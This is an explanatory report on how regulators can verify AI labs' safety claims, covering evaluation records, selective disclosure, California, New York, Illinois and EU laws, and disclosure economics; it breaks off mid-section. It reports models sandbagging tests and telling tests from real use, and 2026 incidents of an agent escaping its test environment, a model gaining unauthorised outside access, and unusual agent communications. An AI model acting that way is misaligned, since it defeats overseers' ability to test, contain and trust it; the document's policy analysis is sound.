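# How regulators can get reliable information about safety practices inside AI labs

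## What does a regulator need to know about an AI lab, and why is it hard to find out?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Governments worry that such a model could help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon, or that its developer could lose control of it. To judge how serious the danger is and whether a company takes enough care, officials need to know how the company trains, tests and uses its models and what has gone wrong. The company holds nearly all of this information. Officials get some of it through compelled disclosure, where the law requires a company to give information to a public authority or the public. Establishing whether that information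 is true and complete is much harder than obtaining it.

Proposals differ on how much officials need to know. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, sets the minimum as mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, with legal protection for employees who blow the whistle. It argues that without such reports, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, ask for information on much more: current and upcoming training runs, how people use each model, the results of safety tests, accidents and near misses, and cases where a company's own safety procedures failed or nobody applied them.

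Outsiders cannot work these things out for themselves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost nobody can repeat the work as a check. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem. Officials may need to know how much computing power went into a model, or what it can do, to show that a law covers its developer, but they cannot demand those facts until they have shown that it does.

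### From training run to incident ticket

Staff first collect, clean and filter the training data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives it broad knowledge, but it does not yet reliably behave as staff want. In post-training, staff shape its behaviour, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others. They usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so they save many versions of the model while developing a single product.

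An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers use evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to train further, use or release. Some are sets of exam questions. In others, known as red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies provide for evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards, and state an intention not to underestimate what the model can do. That intention matters because a model's score depends on how much effort testers make. The same model may do far better with good instructions, extra software tools and several attempts.

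At OpenAI, employees get a new model before customers do. The company's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, and once the model reaches internal deployment, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. A model can therefore do harm well before its release.

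Senior people decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is a safety framework, a developer's statement of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Under the April 2025 version, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. At this point the public usually sees a system card, the developer's own report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

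Incident handling begins with an alert from monitoring software, a user's complaint or an employee's concern. Under the same OpenAI framework, staff judge how severe the event is, look for its root cause, fix what they can and decide whether the law requires them to report it. They may also write up what they learned.

Staff make working records of all this at the time, for the company's own use. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists evidence that an auditor would want from each phase of a model's life, with a check to run on it. Many of the records and questions below come from that list.

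| Stage | Working records | A question they can help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Run configurations (the settings of a training run), training logs, data-filtering logs, the change history of the code, saved versions of the model | Did anyone change the training code without authorisation? |
| Evaluation | Test transcripts, raw scores, red-team logs, notes on abandoned runs | How hard did the testers try, and what did the model do? |
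| Internal use | Access logs, monitoring alerts | Who used the model before release, and with what permissions? |
| Release | Safety recommendations, release decisions, board papers and minutes | Did the release go ahead despite unresolved concerns or dissent? |
| Incidents | Incident tickets, root-cause analyses, retrospectives | Did the company fix the cause, or only the case in hand? |

One of their checks is simply to compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the model on sale is the one staff tested. Records can also disappear without anyone hiding anything. In a hypothetical audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, routine deletion had wiped key data from the incident logs before the investigation.

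### Four ways to end up misinformed

A hypothetical lab gives its new model 200 laboratory problems to test whether the model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. Under the lab's safety framework, a model that gets at least 50% correct needs stronger safeguards before release. A regulator asks how the test went.

The company might lie, for example by reporting that the model solved 41% of the problems when it solved 62%. This is the crudest way to mislead an official and probably the riskiest, because the transcripts would contradict the report and several employees would know the real number.

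The company could also leave the test out of its report. Suppose the model again scores 62% on the virus test, but the report accurately describes the lab's tests on hacking and chemical weapons and doesn't mention viruses. An official could check every sentence and find no error. To notice the omission, the official would need a list of all the tests that staff ran, from a source other than the report.

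Selected evidence is harder to catch because the regulator gets an answer to its question. Suppose staff ran the virus test five times with different instructions, tools and numbers of attempts, and the scores ranged from 38% to 62%. The company reports the 38%, describes that run correctly and attaches its transcripts. Staff could even defend the choice by arguing that this run came closest to ordinary use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares AI firms to banks, which tend to game stress tests (exercises that estimate whether a bank would survive a crisis), and suggests that AI firms may have considerable room to manipulate what they share.

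Finally, the regulator may be misinformed even if everyone is honest. Suppose the model scores 41% on every run and the company hands over everything it has. Three months after release, an outside user gives the model better tools and it scores 62%. The testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, or the model may have done worse under test than it does elsewhere, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed before release.

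Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and undetected. OpenAI's governance framework treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that monitored internal use of a new model exposed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access to the model.

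Honest ignorance needs different remedies from the other three. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) distinguishes secrecy, which disclosure can in principle remove, from a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what their overseers can assess, which disclosure alone does not close. A fine for false statements would deter the lab that wrote 41% when it knew the answer was 62%, but not the lab that believed its own 41%. In the second case, the regulator needs better tests or evidence from the model's actual use.

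### Written for work, written for the regulator

After the virus test, an employee at the invented lab might write in the internal chat, "62 on the bio test, that's over the line, who's telling leadership?" In its filing, the lab might tell the regulator that evaluation results informed its decisions on safeguards. Both statements are true, but the filing is an example of strategic documentation, meaning records that people write or withhold with a regulator or a court in mind. Such records may be literally accurate and still mislead.

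A company can have honest reasons to write documents specifically for officials. Raw training logs are nearly useless to a reader without an explanation, and somebody has to write that explanation. OpenAI is open about having documents for different purposes. OpenAI (2026) announced its governance framework as "a public governance document focused on specific regulatory obligations" and named the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its internal practice. But both documents describe how the company intends to behave, while the record of what staff did with a particular model is in the transcripts, tickets and minutes.

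Working records can also become less reliable over time if a regulator asks for them. Engineers who expect an official to read their tickets may start to write for the official, or move frank discussions to phone calls. They may copy in a lawyer so that the company can claim legal privilege, the rule that lets it withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

If an AI lab makes its safety claims public, rivals, researchers, journalists and its own employees may recognize false ones. But public disclosure also informs anyone who wants to steal or misuse the model, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety details should stay confidential. Kolt and colleagues would give commercially sensitive details of training and development only to governments, but would share information on risks, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well as governments.

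Confidential disclosure to an authority allows far more detail than public disclosure, but only the officials can then catch a mistake. They need the skill to understand what they receive and the security to protect it. Wills points out in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that access to company secrets can make a supervisor a target for hackers. Confidential submissions may still not be candid, since a company can draft them as carefully as it would a press release.

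### Why banks, drug makers and consumer products?

Regulators in older fields have faced the same problem for decades. A bank's safety depends on thousands of loans and trades that few people outside it can follow. A tablet from a spoiled batch can look just like one from a good batch, so a drug inspector relies heavily on the factory's production records. The seller of a faulty heater often hears from injured customers before any agency does. In each case the firm runs a complicated operation, knows much more about it than the regulator does, and can hurt a lot of people if it makes mistakes.

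Regulators in other industries use different tools to get information. Bank supervisors examine banks through recurring, confidential reviews of their records, systems and staff. Drug regulators rely on inspections, visiting sites to compare what a company reports with what it does. Consumer protection agencies can issue a civil investigative demand, a court-enforceable order to produce documents, written answers or testimony. Wills favours the banking approach for AI because supervisors who can read internal documents and interview employees at all levels build expertise before anyone knows which fixed rules to write.

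By comparison, outsiders have seen little of AI labs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AI systems faced less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Access has widened a little since then. In November, OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with METR and three other outside organisations.

Models change much faster than tablets, though. A factory may follow one recipe for years, whereas Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days. Developers also adjust models and the software around them between releases, so Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. A company's own rules can become outdated too. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*,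 OpenAI declared in August 2026 that its original Preparedness Framework, largely written in December 2023, was obsolete for systems capable of autonomous hacking.

The lack of agreed standards for a good test is probably the more serious difference. A drug inspector can compare a batch result with a written specification. Other safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that computer scientists cannot yet give assurances of that kind for AI. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, because a model can reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and acknowledges that it is hard to make such documents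 as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An official with every transcript of the hypothetical virus test would still have to decide, without an accepted specification, whether 200 problems were enough and whether 50% was a sensible limit.

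## What can regulators demand from AI labs today?

Laws in California and the European Union already require frontier developers to disclose safety information. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Under all three state laws, each company must publish its own safety rules, and the state can sue if the company breaks or misrepresents them. EU officials can ask for much more, including access to the model itself, but lawyers disagree about whether officials can ask before a model goes on the market.

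| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | AI Office can enforce since August 2, 2026 |
| Who must disclose | Developers that train with over 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds | Closely follows California and New York | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for the riskiest, presumed above 10^25 operations |
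| What the public gets | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Safety framework; report on each new model; rules on publishing audit results | Summary of training content |
| What officials get | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | The same, plus ownership and contact details | Regular summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Technical documentation and other information on request; incident reports |
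| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who may check | Attorney general, by suing | Attorney general, by suing; a state office can add reporting rules | Independent auditor, every year | AI Office, or experts it appoints, by testing the model |
| Cost of a false statement | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

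### California: publish your own rules, then keep them

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that gives bad medical advice to one patient at a time falls outside the definition, however many patients it harms.

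Each large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using a model internally. The legislature set no limit on risk. Companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but a company that then violates its framework breaks the law.

That gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Suppose the lab from the virus test has written that a score of 50% triggers stronger safeguards. If the model scores 62% and the lab releases it without those safeguards, the attorney general has a simple case. If the framework had only promised to take evaluation results into account, a violation would be hard to prove. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material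 change.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A smaller developer needs to include only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An ordinary system card can serve as the report. Because the law requires only summaries, the developer can keep test transcripts and the scores from individual runs private.

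SB 53 doesn't require a public report for a model that only employees use, because it counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party. Instead, large developers must send confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. A company that has done no assessments has nothing to summarise, but it would have to explain how that fits with the internal-use section of its framework.

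According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report incidents took effect at the start of 2026. The state's first annual summary of incidents, due by January 1, 2027, will give only anonymised, aggregated information, so outsiders may learn that incidents happened but not at which labs.

### What a false statement costs in California

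SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company can still be in violation for an unreasonable claim it sincerely believed.

The invented lab would plainly break the rule by reporting 41% when the real score was 62%. Reporting only the 38% run might also break it, as a misleading statement. Leaving out the virus test is harder to classify, because the ban covers statements and an omission may not count as one. The attorney general could argue that the report as a whole was misleading, or that it lacked a required summary of an assessment, but would first have to find out that the test existed. The lab that honestly measured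 41% would probably not have broken the rule if its testing was reasonable, but a judge would find that hard to decide because testers themselves have no agreed standard.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely counts as large, with $500 million, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public finding that a company lied about safety might hurt it more than the fine. Developers below that revenue threshold must also tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for them if they don't.

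SB 53 gives California officials limited means to check what AI labs report. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law does not entitle it to visit a lab, interview engineers or read test transcripts. A company may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law creates no routine procedure for officials to read that text. The attorney general can use general powers to subpoena records during an investigation, but those powers help most once someone has a reason to investigate.

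*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a way to trust companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. Judging by the statute's text, companies already have that freedom, but most of the verification is not yet in place. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

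### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has changed considerably since the state legislature first passed it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, the governor negotiated changes with lawmakers before signing the original act in December 2025, then signed the amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026.

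The amended text in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449* repeats much of SB 53 word for word, including the ban on false statements and its good-faith exception. The differences are small but mostly favour the regulator. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while a California framework must describe how the company approaches it. A company needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than quarterly. Later violations can cost $3 million each.

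New York's amendment also gives the job to a different kind of agency, placing a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares, and cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement names the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contact people. A developer that fails to file it, or to correct false information in it, owes $1,000 a day on top of any other penalty. The statement contains nothing about training or tests, and its main use is to give officials a list of the developers that accept that the law covers them, with contacts at each one.

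The RAISE Act provides for no inspections, even though its AI office sits within a regulator that examines banks. But the office can write rules, and the Act lets it consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident or direct delivery of frameworks. It could therefore ask labs for more detail without going back to the legislature. This may prove to be the law's most useful provision, though the office may never use it.

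The office is also new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a news site that follows AI failures. A week later the attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The state will therefore have people to receive the reports and sue over them, but it is less clear whether it will have people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

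Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the audit requirement as a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act's definitions, thresholds and structure closely track those two laws.

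According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), summaries of risk from internal use go to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and incident reports go to both that agency and the attorney general. The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

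Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from self-reported documents towards independent verification. That seems right, but a compliance auditor checks only whether the company did what its framework and the law required. If the invented lab's framework sets the limit at 50% and the lab respects it, the lab may pass even if 50% was a foolish limit. The audit's value also depends heavily on what the auditor gets to see. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) indicates that the law has rules on access, record-keeping and publishing the results.

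Other states may copy the template. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, and its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If the template spreads, companies will be able to satisfy many states with nearly the same documents. That is convenient, but the template's weaknesses, such as the lack of a right to inspect records, will spread too.

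### The EU can ask for the file, and for the model

The EU AI Act relies less on publication. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on its design, training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The documentation must cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how much computing power the training took. The provider must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

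Article 55 sets further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. These providers must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Their documentation must also describe how they tested the model and what they found. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will.

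Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission has to state the legal basis and purpose of its request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. The wording is broad enough to include working records, so an official could ask the invented lab for a list of every virus test it ran, with the transcripts, and not just a summary written for publication.

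If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The provider may have to grant access through the interface that customers' software uses, or by other technical means, including source code. Officials can then rerun a test with better tools and more attempts, which can help reveal results the provider left out or capabilities it underestimated in good faith. However, neither article provides for site visits or staff interviews, so officials can more easily learn what a model can do than how a company decided to release it.

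Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties, refuses access to a model, ignores a request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Incomplete information is itself grounds for a fine. If officials ask for every virus test and the company leaves one out, they do not need to show that the rest of the answer was misleading.

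### The first requests, and the models nobody released

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed the first information requests under these powers on August 29. The requests, which focused on systemic risk, went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and, by this account, more than 30 other suppliers, although the Commission did not publish the list.

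That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), drawing on a Euronews report of October 14, says that the AI Office asked both companies for information about these incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

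OpenAI's voluntary report of August 26 may show why officials wanted more. Huxiu credits it with a detailed account of the model's escape and of four kinds of misbehaviour. But the same commentary cites outside security experts who found that OpenAI staff had seen unusual communications between agents during tests in May and June and had let training continue. It criticises the report for leaving this out. If that is correct, the report was much more informative about the model than about the people supervising it. Officials could use a request under Article 91 to ask directly about those weeks.

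The companies may have a good argument for refusing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for those purposes before release. OpenAI's model was for internal research and, according to Huxiu, the company never planned to release it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act does not apply to development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service.

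Bot Mutiny reports, citing an unnamed official, that the Commission will leave the testing phase alone but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The text gives this reading some support, since the exemption for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, to collect data, and an accidental break-in does not fit that definition well. A provider must also notify the Commission when it knows that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, which is perhaps better evidence that lawmakers expected some duties to begin before release.

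Officials may be able to avoid the question for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and the AI Office can ask how the companies secure, test and monitor them. The answers would probably reveal a good deal about practices the companies also apply to unreleased models. This would not work for a developer that kept its best model entirely to itself. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use whether or not a release follows, but they give much less detail than the EU can get about its narrower set of models.

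As of the October report there were requests but no findings that either company had broken the Act.

### Washington has an accord and three bills

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 with AI developers contains no penalties. A company that withheld information it had agreed to share would face embarrassment and an angry administration, which can be serious for a firm that wants government contracts. However, a general federal statute makes it a crime, with up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to the executive branch, even if the statement was voluntary. Prosecutors must prove that the person knew the statement was false, which would be much easier with the faked 41% than with the favourable choice of a test run.

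The Federal Trade Commission has sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, and an October 2026 federal order deals with incident reporting. Neither creates a permanent federal regulator with the right to inspect a lab.

Three bills would create one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a programme of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who would do the looking:

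- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would embed government evaluators in AI companies. They would test models before internal as well as external deployment, so officials would not have to wait for a release.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a licence before release. It relies on independent verification organisations to do the testing. A company that wants to sell its model would have a strong reason to answer questions, since silence would delay the sale.
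- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also uses independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. It would produce information about models without a fixed federal line against which to judge them.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but they see its timetable as the biggest problem. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not arrive until July 2028. It is also doubtful that Congress will pass it. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, had reached the House floor by mid-September.

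### Can the government make a company speak?

Any American law that forces a company to publish something may conflict with the First Amendment, which protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, the government may require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not too burdensome. But if a law makes a company express a view on a disputed subject, the state may have to show that the law is the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

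A 2022 California law made large social media companies report twice a year to the attorney general, who had to publish the reports, on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that these reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because they went beyond commercial facts and made companies reveal their opinions on controversial questions. California later settled and gave up that part of the law.

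A developer could make a similar argument against a published safety framework. Whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is contested, and SB 53 makes the company write about it in terms the legislature chose. The state could reasonably reply that a test score is a fact about a product, that the framework describes the company's own conduct, and that the company sets its own thresholds. The developer's argument is probably strongest against requirements to judge danger and weakest against requirements to report what staff tested and what happened. Regulators would often like the judgement as well.

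xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested the limits with a narrower law. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used for training. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets without compensation. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case. Training data is closer to the plain facts of *Zauderer* than a company's opinion of extremism, but it is also something that rivals would love to read about, and so the trade-secret claim carries more weight here than it did for X.

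Confidential reporting to an agency differs legally from public disclosure because the company does not have to address the public or be heard endorsing the state's view of a controversy. Companies routinely give agencies tax returns, accident reports and accounts, and courts mostly ask whether the agency has authority to demand the information, whether the demand is reasonably specific and whether the information is relevant. These tests are much easier to pass than those for compelled public statements. SB 53's requirements to submit summaries of internal risk and incident reports are therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than its requirement to publish frameworks. Because the law is severable, a court could strike down the public requirements and keep the confidential ones.

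Sending reports to an official isn't enough by itself to protect a reporting requirement, though. The reports in *X Corp.* went to the attorney general first, but that didn't protect the requirement because publication came next. Even a requirement to report in confidence can fail. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. The case concerned freedom of association, which an AI lab's training logs hardly involve. But the state's promise of secrecy was also hard to believe, because its staff had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on a public website.

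## When does a company tell its regulator the truth?

Many people at AI labs would tell an official the truth because they think it is right. Officials can't count on that at every company, so economists ask when a company that cares only about its own interests would reveal bad news. Sometimes it would disclose it without any legal duty, because staying silent would look worse than the news itself.

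### How silence gives a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are inside, and the seller can be vague about the number but can't lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, a seller who promises nothing has an empty box. Economists call this unravelling.

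The same argument applies to three AI labs whose safeguards block 90%, 60% and 20% of attempts to get dangerous help from a model. The regulator knows the three figures but not which lab has which, and it supervises a lab more lightly if it expects the lab's safeguards to be better. Each lab can prove its figure or stay silent.

1. If all three stay silent, the regulator can only assume the average, about 57%, for each. The 90% lab does better by proving its figure.
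2. The two silent labs now average 40%, so the 60% lab also does better by proving its figure.
3. The regulator can now work out that the last lab's figure is 20%, and that lab gains nothing by staying silent.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses which facts to show a buyer or a regulator.

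The result holds only under demanding conditions: labs can't lie, every lab wants to look as safe as possible, and proving a figure costs little. The regulator must also know that each lab has a figure and assume the worst about any lab that withholds it. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes verification to an extreme, since the buyer in it can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

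Disclosure is often difficult or damaging. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who might need to teach a patient four years of medical school to explain his research on ulcers. An AI lab could have similar trouble explaining an evaluation, or might give away trade secrets. If proving a figure hurts a lab as much as losing 25 points in the regulator's estimate, the 90% lab still discloses. The 60% lab would end up with the equivalent of 35%, so it prefers to stay silent and let the regulator assume 40%. If the harm were equal to only 10 points, it would disclose too. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) explains that such harms prevent unravelling only when they are large enough to offset the benefits of disclosure.

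A regulator may also learn less when it has few options, a problem that *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies. Suppose the regulator can only approve or block a model, and approves it if it expects the safeguards to stop at least half of all attempts. If all three labs stay silent, the regulator relies on their average of 57% and approves all three models, including the 20% lab's. The 90% lab has no reason to disclose its result because its model is approved anyway.

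Officials also have limited time to read. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller may report the most favourable ones. In the earlier virus test, five runs gave scores from 38% to 62%, where a higher score meant a more dangerous model. A lab that has to send only one result will send the 38%. A sceptical official can assume that the other four runs scored at least as high, but only if the official knows about them. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the common finding that unravelling fails in disclosure models when outsiders don't know how much evidence a company has and the company can't prove that it has no more.

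### When silence could be ignorance

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. He argued, according to *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), that outsiders can't be sure whether a manager has any information. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

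Suppose there are six labs, two with each of the figures above. One lab in each pair has measured its safeguards, but the regulator can't tell which. The labs that measured 90% and 60% publish their results. Of the four that stay silent, three don't know their figure and one knows that its figure is 20%. Together they average 47.5%, so the regulator rates the lab hiding its 20% at more than twice its true figure. The regulator also rates the other three below their true average of 57%, even though they aren't hiding a result.

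A lab that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test, because someone could leak a result it tried to hide. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk don't prevent this. A legal duty to run the test would help, because officials would then know that a lab that reported no result had either hidden one or illegally skipped the test.

People also seem less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple game in which one player had private information and could share it or keep quiet before a second player acted. The first players shared good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the second player to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many of the second players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated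 feedback.

A professional regulator may be harder to fool than a player in an experiment. But an AI regulator gets little of the feedback that would make it more suspicious, because it deals with only a few companies and may take years to learn what a silent one was hiding.

A regulator can remove some of this guesswork by asking for a full list of tests, because a lab that wants to hide a result must then refuse or lie.

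### What a lie is worth

A company that considers only money will hide bad news when *C* > *p* × *F*, where *C* is the cost of revealing the news, *p* is the chance that officials detect the lie, and *F* is the penalty if they do.

In this hypothetical example, a lab knows that its model scored 62% on the virus test. Reporting the score would delay the launch, which would cost $50 million. The table compares the maximum fine under California's SB 53 with a fine of 3% of annual turnover, the percentage the EU uses in setting its maximum.

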